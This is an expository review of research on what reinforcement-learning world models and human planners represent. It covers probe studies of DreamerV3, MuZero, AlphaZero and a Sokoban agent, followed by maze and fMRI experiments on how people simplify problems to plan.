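To test whether a trained network's latent states contain information about a known variable, a researcher freezes the network, records those states, and fits a small predictor, called a probe, to recover the variable from them. The score is usually R², the share of the variable's variation that the probe accounts for on data not used to fit it. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always predicts the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

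The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could compute the variable on its own from scattered information. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, used linear probes and counted a variable as present if the probe's score exceeded its score on comparison models by a set margin. Passing such a threshold shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but showing that the agent uses it requires changing or removing the information and observing the effect.

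A score below the threshold establishes less, because a linear probe can miss information that the latent state contains. Suppose a latent state records the room and the vase's condition as two separate numbers, each 0 or 1. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe for "room B with the vase intact, or room A with it broken" scores 0, although the latent state contains everything needed to answer. In one of Vakalis's experiments, a variable scored about −0.03 on the probe, but the source of information behind it still slightly improved the model's predictions on new data.

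### One reward and four variables

Vakalis's main experiment used a model in the style of DreamerV3, an agent whose world model learns to reconstruct observations and predict rewards. Four slowly changing variables determined part of each 64-by-64 image, and a distractor that varied much more strongly determined the rest. A linear probe could recover the four variables from the raw images with an R² of about 0.85, so if they were missing from the latent state, training had failed to keep them.

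The model's state has two parts, one that carries memory forward and one that is sampled anew at each step. When the model could use both parts to predict the target, it used the memory and left the four variables out of the sampled part. Vakalis therefore had the model predict the target from the sampled part alone, and probed that part.

In the first comparison, the model had to predict a fixed weighted sum of the four variables. The probe recovered the four variables with an R² of only 0.10, although it recovered the weighted sum with 0.49. When the model had to predict all four variables, their R² rose to 0.765. In a separate check, training the model to predict a value that depended on the distractor made it keep the distractor instead (0.87). The two main conditions also differed in how the model encoded its target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of variables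 predicted.

A second experiment does. Vakalis varied the number of independent quantities in the target, which the paper calls the supervision rank:

supervision rank = rank(UᵀΣU)

Each column of U holds the weights of one target, and Σ describes how the variables vary together in the data. Targets x, y and x + y have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two. If x and y were perfectly correlated in the data, the rank would be 1.

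The latent state came to contain as many of the variables as there were independent targets, from one to four. Giving a single target more weight still added only one variable, and shuffling the targets between examples added none. The counts were the same when the model predicted the targets through its value head, and R² for the whole set rose from 0.11 with one target to 0.27, 0.47 and 0.55 with two, three and four. These value-head counts are averages over three runs, and one run with two targets was ambiguous.

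Value equivalence would predict this, since each additional value function rules out more models. A larger reward can't substitute for more varied rewards, because multiplying the reward for one weighted sum by ten still gives an agent no reason to learn the variables in it separately.

The evidence comes from a preprint by a single author, who built the environments so that the right answers were known. The exact count holds for targets that are weighted sums. A natural reward can depend nonlinearly on several variables, and may then require more than one of them even though it is a single number.

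### Useful information that training leaves out

A network can also fail to learn something that can be inferred from its data. In another of Vakalis's environments, one hidden number set how strongly each value in a sequence depended on the one before. No single frame showed this number, but a simple statistic computed from successive frames recovered it with an R² of 0.81. Probes did not detect it in any of five models trained only to predict the next token (the next item in the coded sequence).

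The likely reason is that the number was of little use for prediction. Vakalis calculated that the best possible running estimate of it would reduce the model's total prediction loss by only about 0.3 per cent. When a model of the same design also had to predict the number, the probe recovered it with an R² of 0.78. A second run memorised its training examples instead, and learned the number properly only after Vakalis raised the weight of that target tenfold. This analysis was exploratory, because it followed a planned test that had failed to find the number.

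In general, the rise in loss from removing a source of information doesn't reliably predict whether a network will use that source. Vakalis built a variable that a model could either read from single frames or infer from how the system responded over time, and measured how much the loss rose without each source. The model relied on single frames in both settings, contrary to the preregistered prediction that it would rely on whichever source raised the loss more when removed. It could, however, learn the variable from the responses when they were the only source (R² = 0.90). Chance also affected which sources the model used, since 9 of 20 otherwise identical training runs picked up the second source in a setting where it was only just learnable.

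### Reconstruction, capacity and data

The reward determines what a network learns only where no other training signal supplies the information. When Vakalis made all four variables plainly visible in every frame, with no dominant distractor, the network learned all four from reconstruction alone. Models with no value target, one value target or a full set represented the same variables, and the agent with one value target earned at least 90 per cent as much as the agent with the full set. An agent that learns to reconstruct its observations can therefore represent much that is irrelevant to its reward.

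Adding a relevant target doesn't remove irrelevant content either. As Vakalis raised the weight on a target in the environment with the distractor, the R² for the task variables rose from 0.55 to 0.88, but the distractor remained readable. Capacity mattered mainly when it was scarce. In a synthetic test, wider latent states held more task variables until the number held matched the supervision rank, and further width added none. When a network has spare capacity, training puts little pressure on it to discard content that helps reduce another loss.

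Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* that DreamerV3's standard training generally can't isolate the variables a task needs, so they add explicit pressure to discard the rest. Their method learns a mask over the latent state, trained to keep dimensions that predict the task's rewards and penalized for the number it keeps. The policy sees only the masked state. But the full latent state must still reconstruct the observations, so irrelevant detail may remain in the network even though the policy can't see it.

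The agent's experience limits how good the mask can be. If a robot never lifts two cubes that look alike but differ in weight, the network cannot learn from its data that weight matters. Feng and colleagues have the agent seek out actions that reveal such hidden differences. The number of different experiences may matter less than what they reveal, since 40 distinct episodes were enough for a model to learn a hidden parameter in one of Vakalis's environments. Smaller sets gave unclear results.

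Training data also has to show which details are irrelevant. When Luo and colleagues trained agents with one fixed photograph as the background and then replaced it with an unfamiliar one, every method struggled. Nothing in training had shown the encoder that the background could change while the task stayed the same.

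## Inspections of trained game-playing agents

MuZero learns its world model only from rewards, values and policies, yet it plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. Researchers have inspected trained MuZero agents to see how close the model comes to value equivalence and how much information about the game its latent states encode. Others have examined its predecessor AlphaZero, which plans with the true rules, and an agent that has no explicit world model.

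### How accurate MuZero's model is

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents each on the cart-and-pole task, Cart Pole, and on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. They trained another 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given state and a sequence of h actions, they measured:

value error = |actual discounted reward over h steps − discounted reward predicted by the model|

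Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent earns 1 for each step the pole stays up. If the pole falls after two steps, the actual discounted total is 1.9. A model that predicts the fall one step too late gives 2.71, so its error is 0.81. To score a whole policy, He and colleagues average the differences between predicted and actual totals over the action sequences the policy would produce, then take the absolute value. An overestimate on one sequence can therefore cancel an underestimate on another.

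The model should be most accurate on its own agent's behaviour, which produced the training data. Its error on that behaviour was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested, which was also the number of steps over which training unrolls the model (10, or 5 in Breakout). The proof about MuZero's loss covers only the agent's current policy, and even for that policy the trained models were not fully value equivalent.

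He et al. took every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole (256 in total) and of 4 actions in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, the learned models made larger errors on sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

No sensible player would try many of those sequences, so He and colleagues also tested each saved model on policies from other points in the same agent's training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about later, better policies. An agent can't find a better policy by planning with a model that gives that policy the wrong value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because 5 steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

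A test of MuZero's search confirmed the problem. MuZero's tree search normally uses a predicted policy, called the policy prior, and a value network. He et al. replaced the value network with random play inside the model, then ran the search with and without the prior. Without the prior, search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but did far worse than the same search using the real game's dynamics, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, search played modestly better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but no better in Breakout. Ordinary MuZero does gain from search in Breakout, so much of that gain probably comes from the value network.

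The prior also steers the search away from action sequences where the model is less accurate. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, value errors were smaller for sequences explored with the prior than for those explored without it. He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mainly by representing values and policies more richly, and that it has only a limited ability to discover better behaviour. If so, two MuZero agents with the same reward but different styles of play could have models that are reliable in different parts of the game.

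### One situation with two latent states

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, used a problem small enough to draw. In MountainCar, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Its state is just a position and a velocity, which MuZero encoded as four numbers. When de Vries and colleagues plotted the latent states, they found the original grid of positions and velocities largely intact, though stretched in some places and compressed in others. No loss had required the network to reproduce it.

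This is a weak test, however, because both variables matter for reaching the top and four numbers are enough to represent both. The result shows that a reward can be enough to teach a network the relevant variables, but it doesn't show what happens to irrelevant ones.

The distortion put states close together if the car could travel between them quickly, and put states with similar positions and velocities far apart if the car needed a long manoeuvre to get from one to the other. The network may have learned how states connect, or it may only have sorted them by value. Both explanations fit the MountainCar result, because the task has one starting region and one goal, so states a few steps apart also have similar values.

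De Vries and colleagues then traced one successful run through the latent space in two ways. First they encoded every real observation, and then they encoded only the first observation and used the dynamics network to predict the later latent states. The two paths should have matched, but they ran through different regions, and repeated experiments gave the same result. MuZero's latent states are therefore not a state abstraction in the strict sense, because the latent state for a situation depends on whether it was encoded from an observation or predicted.

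This did less harm than one might expect from the plots. In a "blindfold" test, the agent saw the true state only at fixed intervals. All versions solved MountainCar with one observation every 10 steps, although training had unrolled the model for only 3 steps. One version, trained with an added loss that pulled predicted latent states towards encoded ones, succeeded with gaps of up to 200 steps. These results come from a single run of each version.

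### Turning latent states back into boards and screens

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero jointly with a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into a picture of the game. They used 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Because the reconstruction loss also shaped the latent states, clear pictures don't show that rewards alone would have preserved the same detail.

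An earlier study, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), suggests that the latent states wouldn't have preserved the whole observation. It compares MuZero with and without a reconstruction loss and finds that the loss makes the model more faithful without fundamentally changing how planning helps. The loss should have added little if the latent states had already held the whole observation in usable form.

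In positions like those from late training, Guei and colleagues' decoder placed the stones correctly on both boards. The decoded Atari pictures had the right outlines but lacked small objects, such as the ball in Breakout. Almost all the reward in Breakout depends on the ball, and this agent scored 359 on average, against 383 for one without a decoder, so its latent states probably contained the ball's position in some form. The ball covers so few pixels that omitting it adds little to the decoder's error. An object's absence from a decoded picture is therefore poor evidence that the agent has discarded it.

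The pictures deteriorated as the dynamics network predicted further ahead. Pictures of boards stayed clear for several moves but were blurry by 20 moves. In the Atari games, errors were larger and affected both the score display and moving objects such as the ball, although the display, unlike the ball, doesn't matter for future reward.

Gomoku gave a clearer example of predicted values staying accurate after board detail is lost. MuZero's search doesn't detect the end of a game, so it continues past the winning move into positions that can't occur. In one search tree, White completes five in a row after Black has already won. The decoded boards for such positions were blurry, but the predicted value still favoured the real winner. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about 10 moves past the end. The latent state preserved the result, which the value loss directly trains the model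 to predict, better than the arrangement of the stones.

Guei and colleagues also explain how MuZero can play well with a faulty model. The search averages many predicted values, and in Go the overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. More search improved play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move. Unlike He and colleagues, they left the policy prior and value network in place, so their results concern the whole system more than the model alone.

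### Newer inspections of world models

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) examined IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models that learn to simulate Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered object positions and scores from both, and more powerful probes did only marginally better. Zhang also shifted the models' internal activity along the directions the probes had found, and their predictions changed accordingly, which is evidence that the models use this information. But a model trained to produce the next screen has to represent the ball and the score whatever the reward is, so these models are a useful contrast with MuZero but provide little evidence about how reward affects what a model represents.

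*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) gives a reason for caution about all such probes. It compares versions of a latent world model on PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Apart from one version whose latent states had collapsed, the versions had success rates from 49 to 93 per cent. Yet state probes scored an R² of 0.89 or 0.90 on each of these, and the scores of action and goal probes varied by only about 0.03. A probe can detect the block's position in the latent state without showing whether a planner can use it well.

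### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed its network for a broad range of human chess concepts at different depths and points in training. The journal version reports that probes could accurately predict many of these concepts from the trained network, although nothing in its training encouraged human-like play.

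Many concepts became predictable only during training, at about the time when AlphaZero's opening play was developing fastest. This timing is evidence that the probes were not computing the concepts entirely by themselves, even though the network receives the whole board. The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts* quotes McGrath and colleagues' finding that the value of the pieces came first, followed by a burst of basic opening knowledge and then a long period of refinement. A second method, which looked for recurring patterns in the network's activity without starting from a list of concepts, also found several that people could interpret.

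Probes for human concepts can find only concepts that people have already named. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) searches for unnamed ones. It treats a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity and uses convex optimisation to find candidates. It then keeps only those that are teachable, meaning that another AI agent can learn them from examples, and novel, meaning that they contain information absent from human games.

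Schut and colleagues turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles with solutions to test whether people could learn them. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles before and after a learning phase, and all four did better afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and small. Four players are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, and practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle might explain part of the improvement. The filters had also already removed every concept that another AI agent couldn't learn, so the results don't show that people can learn every concept in AlphaZero.

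Work on another chess network points to a larger gap. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to 50–65 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent if a concept were present in half the test positions. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper representations as alien. A milder reading is that the later layers combine the concepts into something closer to a choice of move, which makes the individual concepts harder to read separately.

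### A plan inside a model-free agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. An agent called DRC plays it well without an explicit world model, and it solves more levels when given extra time to compute before moving. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* whether DRC plans or has only learned elaborate rules of thumb.

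DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on those numbers to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never." These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions from memory, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

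Some of these routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and a route sometimes changed after running into an obstacle. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate.

To test whether the agent used the routes, the researchers edited them in its memory. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probe's "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in per cent, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

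| Edited route | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | from the probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| The agent's own path | random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| A box's path | from the probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| A box's path | random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Results with random vectors varied widely from one set to another, but the gap is large, especially in the third layer. This is stronger evidence than a probe score, because the edits changed what the agent did over a whole level. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it rests mainly on examples of routes changing. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. But DRC's board-shaped memory suits Sokoban unusually well, and they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

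The plan found by the probes is also narrower than the world model in Richens and colleagues' theorem. It covers what will happen along the agent's intended route, whereas a full transition model would cover every possible move. It also depends on the reward, since the same board would call for different arrows if the agent earned points for pushing boxes into corners. Such an agent might still represent box movements square by square, because in Sokoban a box's next position depends only on what is around it. A new reward would then change the plan but could leave its square-by-square format the same.

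### How much the shared reward explains

AlphaZero's chess concepts don't show that an agent with a narrow reward forms general, human-like concepts, or that networks keep information their training gives them no use for. Winning at chess is narrow only in that the result is a single number. Almost any piece can affect that result, so chess has few irrelevant details like the lamp in the robot's house. AlphaZero's network also learns to predict how promising each legal move is, which gives it many targets instead of one. In Vakalis's experiments, latent states gained about one variable for each independent target.

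Chess players have the same reward as AlphaZero, and that reward shaped their vocabulary. They have terms for king safety and passed pawns because these help decide games, but no term for the total distance of the pieces from the left edge of the board. Human chess concepts are in effect features that people have found useful for winning, so a network trained to win can be expected to encode many of them.

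The shared reward can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't guarantee shared concepts. Schut and colleagues found ideas in AlphaZero that were missing from human games. World champions could still learn from these ideas, even after years of pursuing the same reward. AlphaZero has played far more games than any person, and more experience can favour finer abstractions.

The rules of the game probably explain some of the overlap as well. An agent that played by the normal rules but earned a point for each pawn it promoted, whoever won, would still need to keep its king safe, because checkmate would end the game and its chance to earn more. King safety would matter to it for the same reason that the vase matters to a robot that slips on the shards. But it would value a drawn endgame quite differently from a normal player, because a position with no winning chances might still allow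 several promotions.

None of these inspections compares agents that play the same game for different rewards, so they can't show how much of the overlap comes from the rules and how much from the reward for winning. Training the pawn-promoting agent and running McGrath and colleagues' probes on it would be a direct test. The most informative concepts would be those that matter for winning but not for promotion. If the probes could decode them as easily as in AlphaZero, the shared reward would explain much less of the overlap than it now appears to.

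## Experiments on how people simplify a problem in order to plan

People change goals many times a day, unlike a game-playing network, which is usually trained on one reward. Psychologists can therefore give people an unfamiliar problem and test, within a minute or so, which parts they kept in mind.

### Categories made for a goal

*Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) studied categories that people construct to serve a goal. One example is "things to take from one's home during a fire", which includes children, dogs, stereos and blankets, though these otherwise have little in common. Ordinary categories such as "birds" follow correlations in the environment, since animals with feathers also tend to fly and build nests. The fire category cuts across those correlations by grouping dogs with stereos and leaving out most other mammals.

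Goal-derived categories had better and worse members, as common ones do. When 12 students ranked how typical items were for goals such as making friends or escaping the Mafia, their average agreement was 0.87, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement. In a further comparison, students agreed about as much on typicality in goal-derived categories (0.56) as in common ones (0.50).

The two kinds of category differed in how well students remembered their words. Three groups of 12 students each learned 48 words in 12 sets of four. Students recalled 58 per cent of the words if the sets came from common categories, 42 per cent if they came from goal-derived ones and 33 per cent if the words in a set were unrelated. On average, they remembered at least one word from 9.4 of the 12 common categories but from only 7.3 of the 12 goal-derived ones, which was no better than for the unrelated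 sets.

In Barsalou's last experiment, students had to name a category that covered four items, such as going to school, getting rich, having a garage sale and getting involved in local politics. Half of them first read a short story about someone with a relevant goal, here a man who had moved to California and had no friends there. Without the story, 12 students gave labels for a goal-derived set that expressed nearly six different ideas on average, compared with just over two with the story. The stories made no difference to how easily students recognised fruit, birds or sports.

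A goal also affects which members of a category count as its best examples. Barsalou's 1985 paper, *Ideals, Central Tendency, and Frequency of Instantiation as Determinants of Graded Structure in Categories*, links typicality in goal-derived categories to how well an item serves the goal rather than how much it resembles the other members. For example, a food very high in calories can be a perfect example of what to avoid on a diet, even if it is nothing like the other foods to avoid.

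### Value-guided construal

Barsalou's experiments show that people group things by goal, but they don't say which details a person should keep when making a plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed an answer, which they call value-guided construal. A construal is the simplified version of a problem that a planner represents in order to plan. In their model it consists of a subset of the problem's causes and effects, such as "this wall blocks my way". The planner finds the best plan π_c as if only the effects in the construal c existed, and then carries out that plan in the real environment. The value of the construal is:

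VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

VOR stands for "value of representation". U(π_c) is the reward the plan earns in the actual task, and |c| is the number of effects in the construal, so each effect lowers VOR by 1. Ho and colleagues give the example of someone who pulls a coffee table across a living room without thinking about the couch. The plan works in the construal, but in the real room the person backs into the couch, which lowers U(π_c).

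A small example maze has five rows and five columns. The planner starts at the left end of the middle row, and the goal is at the right end. Obstacle 1 fills the middle column from the middle row down to the bottom edge. Obstacles 2 and 3 each fill one of the bottom corners. As in the paper's mazes, each step gives a reward of −1 until the planner reaches the goal, and γ = 0.99.

| Construal | What the plan does in the real maze | U | Number of obstacles | VOR |
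|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | walks straight ahead and gets stuck | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| obstacle 1 | goes around in 6 steps | −5.85 | 1 | −6.85 |
| obstacles 1 and 2 | goes around in 6 steps | −5.85 | 2 | −7.85 |
| all three | goes around in 6 steps | −5.85 | 3 | −8.85 |
| obstacles 2 and 3 | walks straight ahead and gets stuck | −100 | 2 | −102 |

The best construal contains only obstacle 1. If the goal were directly above the start, the best construal would be empty, even though the maze would look almost the same.

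Ho and colleagues allow for some noise by giving each construal a probability proportional to exp(VOR/α), with α = 0.1. In this example, the planner is about 22,000 times as likely to represent obstacle 1 alone as to represent obstacles 1 and 2. The model's prediction of how aware a person will be of an obstacle is the sum of the probabilities of all the construals that contain it.

Such a construal doesn't merge any states, since the planner still tracks its exact position. It is closer to the robot's world model that was wrong about the lamp, because it contains errors that don't spoil the plan. But it can also leave out things that affect value. Suppose obstacle 1 were a strip of mud that made the straight route worse by 2.5. Going around would then be better by about 0.5, which is less than the penalty for representing the mud, so the best construal would leave the mud out and the planner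 would walk through it.

### The maze experiments

Ho and colleagues tested the model on 825 people recruited online. In the first experiment, each person used the arrow keys to steer a blue circle through twelve mazes of 11 by 11 squares. Every maze had a black cross in the centre and seven blue obstacles. Participants earned a bonus of $0.10 for reaching the goal without pausing too long. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

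People might notice an obstacle only because they move past it. A second version of the experiment therefore made the obstacles invisible once participants took their first step. The obstacles still blocked the way, so participants had to plan the whole route in advance. On half of these trials, participants gave their ratings after only two steps.

Self-rated awareness is also an indirect measure. For a third experiment, Ho and colleagues designed four "critical" mazes, in which some obstacles mattered to the choice of route but lay far from the best route. Half of the participants rated their awareness. The other half saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze.

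In the last two experiments the obstacles were hidden at first, and participants uncovered them one at a time by moving the mouse over them. This is the clearest measure of omission, because an obstacle that a participant never uncovered can't have entered the plan, while one that a participant fails to recall may have been used and then forgotten. But uncovering an obstacle takes a hand movement, which may make people more selective than they would be if they could see the whole maze.

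The table shows how much each measure changed when the model's prediction for an obstacle rose by one standard deviation.

| Experiment | People | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles visible throughout | 161 | awareness (0 to 1) | +0.13 |
| Obstacles disappear at the first step | 162 | awareness (0 to 1) | +0.12 |
| Critical mazes | 78 | awareness (0 to 1) | +0.18 |
| Critical mazes | 78 | picking the right obstacle | odds × 1.9 |
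| Hidden obstacles, first set of mazes | 167 | uncovering the obstacle | odds × 2.0 |
| Hidden obstacles, critical mazes | 179 | uncovering the obstacle | odds × 2.2 |

Two control groups did no planning. One looked at the same mazes for as long as the planners had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along a planner's exact route. The analysis controlled for these groups' answers to test whether seeing the maze and moving through it were enough to explain the planners' answers. For recall accuracy they mostly weren't, since the model's coefficient fell only from 0.65 to 0.58. The coefficient fell from 0.175 to 0.054 for awareness and from 0.104 to 0.039 for confidence in recall. Both of these effects remained statistically clear, but looking and moving may explain a good part of the awareness that planners reported.

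### Rival explanations of the same data

Ho and colleagues then compared value-guided construal with ten other predictors. Two came from heuristic search, in which a planner mentally tries out promising routes in the full maze and notices obstacles as a side effect. Others were distances, such as the distance from an obstacle to the participant's path. The researchers put all the predictors into one statistical model, removed them one at a time and measured how much the AIC rose. The AIC is a score that is lower when a model fits the data better or uses fewer parameters. A larger rise means that the remaining predictors accounted for less of what the removed one had explained.

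| Measure | Rise without value-guided construal | Strongest rival | Rise without that rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, obstacles visible | 499 | distance from path taken | 1,080 |
| Awareness, obstacles disappear, full trials | 280 | distance from path taken | 508 |
| Awareness, obstacles disappear, trials cut short | 204 | distance from best path | 244 |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | distance from path taken | 72 |
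| Recall accuracy, critical mazes | 112 | distance from path taken | 6 |
| Uncovering, first set of mazes | 292 | distance from best path | 163 |
| Uncovering, critical mazes | 181 | overlap with expected route | 94 |

The "expected route" in the last row is the route a person would take if the maze had no obstacles. In the ordinary mazes, closeness to the path predicted awareness better than value-guided construal did, but most of the obstacles that matter in those mazes are near the path, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Value-guided construal did much better in the critical mazes, which do separate them, but this evidence comes from only four mazes.

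The start, the goal and the obstacles all changed from trial to trial, so the experiments compare different obstacles within a maze. They don't compare the same obstacle under two different goals, which would test more directly whether the goal determines what people represent.

Mazes are also much simpler than most of the situations in which people plan. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that earlier work on value-guided construal used simple, discrete tasks for experimental control, and extends the model to driving. For a driver about to overtake, a representation that includes the cars in the next lane has a higher value than one with only the car in front, because a plan that ignores the next lane could end in a crash.

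### Do people choose a construal or run into one?

To find the best construal of a maze with seven obstacles, Ho and colleagues' program made a plan for each of the 128 possible subsets of the obstacles and tested every plan in the full maze. A person who could do all of this mentally would not need to simplify the maze. Ho and colleagues say the procedure isn't meant to describe how people think, and that they asked only whether people's construals match the best ones.

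Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, describe a cheaper process that could produce similar construals. Their planner starts with almost nothing in mind and repeats a short cycle:

1. Imagine the next step of the current plan.
2. Look at the part of the scene where that step leads.
3. If an object is in the way, add it to the construal and plan again from there.
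4. Forget objects with a probability that depends on how long ago they were added.

In the small maze, this planner first plans a straight path, which runs into obstacle 1, and then plans a way around the obstacle. It reaches the best construal after two plans, whereas an exhaustive search would have made eight. It never considers obstacles 2 and 3, so it never establishes that they are irrelevant.

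Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data from Ho and colleagues' mazes. For recall in the critical mazes, predicted and actual memory correlated at 0.95 for the just-in-time model and 0.93 for value-guided construal. The two models' predictions also correlated with each other at 0.95, so these data are little help in choosing between them. A person who imagines a promising route, finds it blocked and turns back will remember the distant obstacle that blocked it, whether or not they weighed its value beforehand.

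The new model's advantage was larger when obstacles were hidden (0.88 against 0.65 in one experiment and 0.95 against 0.74 in the other). But those experiments suit the model especially well, because participants had to discover the obstacles along the way and so couldn't have compared complete construals beforehand.

A better test came from a different task, in which people predicted where a ball would land after falling through a set of fixed bumpers. In a first experiment with 220 people, both models again predicted memory for the bumpers well (0.87 against 0.82). Chen and colleagues then built scenes for which the models make different predictions, and asked people which of five buckets on the ground the ball would fall into. The ball was sure to hit some bumpers that didn't affect which bucket it fell into. Others had a large effect if the ball hit them, but the chance of that was only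 even. Value-guided construal predicts that people will leave out the first kind and remember the second, while the just-in-time model predicts better memory for the first.

People better remembered the bumpers that made no difference. With settings carried over from the first experiment, the just-in-time model's predictions correlated with memory at 0.84, and those of value-guided construal at −0.65. So people kept details they could have dropped without changing their answer. This makes sense if they had to imagine the collision to learn that it didn't matter, and by then they had already represented the bumper.

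The result is evidence against the idea that people optimise a construal before they start. Construals could still depend on goals, because a goal can determine which path a person imagines, and the path determines which objects they come across. Participants in the task also made a prediction rather than choosing an action, so people may be more selective when they plan. Chen and colleagues add that both of their tasks used still scenes that stayed in view, with one object to track and few others that mattered. They suggest that on a familiar journey, people may recall a set of useful landmarks from past experience before they imagine anything.

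*How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of maze, but participants had to fix their gaze on one point before each maze appeared. Afterwards they rated their awareness of every obstacle. Spatial proximity affected which parts of a maze were available for planning, and people formed useful construals more easily when the relevant obstacles were all on one side, which fits how visual attention spreads. Value-guided construal can't explain this by itself because it gives every obstacle the same penalty wherever it is. If attention works like a spotlight, an irrelevant obstacle next to a relevant one is hard to leave out, and two relevant obstacles on opposite sides are hard to take in together.

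da Silva Castanheira and colleagues don't reject value-guided construal. They add the effects of attention to it, and they report that the strength of these effects varies considerably between people. Two people with the same goal in the same maze may therefore plan with different construals.

### Simplifications that outlast their usefulness

A construal can also depend on the problem a person solved before. Psychologists have long known of "functional fixedness", in which people who think of an object in terms of its usual use fail to see its other uses. For instance, someone who sees a box only as a container may not think of standing a candle on it.

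Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, propose that this rigidity comes from avoiding the mental effort of representing details, as in the maze model, and of switching between representations. In two preregistered online studies, they let participants choose between different families of simplified representations. They conclude that both kinds of effort affect which simplifications people select.

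Suppose that someone's current construal leads to a plan worth −8, while another construal with the same number of details leads to one worth −6. If switching carries a one-time penalty of 3, keeping the old construal is better for a single problem, because switching gains only 2. Over two problems of the same kind, switching gains 4, which outweighs the penalty. An observer who saw only the choice to keep the old construal might think that the person had failed to notice the better one, or cared less about the goal.

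In the theory of exact merging, the reward and the dynamics are enough to determine which distinctions an agent needs. But what a person represents also depends on what they represented recently, so it is harder to infer their goals from what they ignore.

### Brain recordings

Behaviour shows which details people remember or use, and brain imaging can add evidence about how they encode them. The studies here used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Researchers compare the patterns of activity that different objects or places evoke in a brain region. If two patterns become more alike when the goal changes, the region may encode the two objects or places more similarly under the new goal.

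In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021) showed people the same objects under different goals. In parts of the prefrontal cortex, the activity pattern for an object changed with how useful it was for the current goal, but sensory regions didn't reorganise in this way. The researchers also found a prefrontal code for usefulness that stayed the same across goals. A brain can therefore hold both goal-dependent and goal-independent descriptions of an object.

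*Ventromedial prefrontal cortex compression during concept learning* (Mack, Preston and Love, 2020) reports a similar dependence on the task when people learn categories. Participants sorted pictures of insects that differed in three features. In some problems the right answer depended on one feature, in others on a combination of two or on all three. The researchers estimated how many independent dimensions were needed to describe the activity in each brain region. As people learned, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, could be described with fewer dimensions for problems that required fewer features. The effect was stronger in people who attended more selectively, according to a model of their choices. Because the insects were the same in every problem, this design comes closer than the mazes to changing only the goal.

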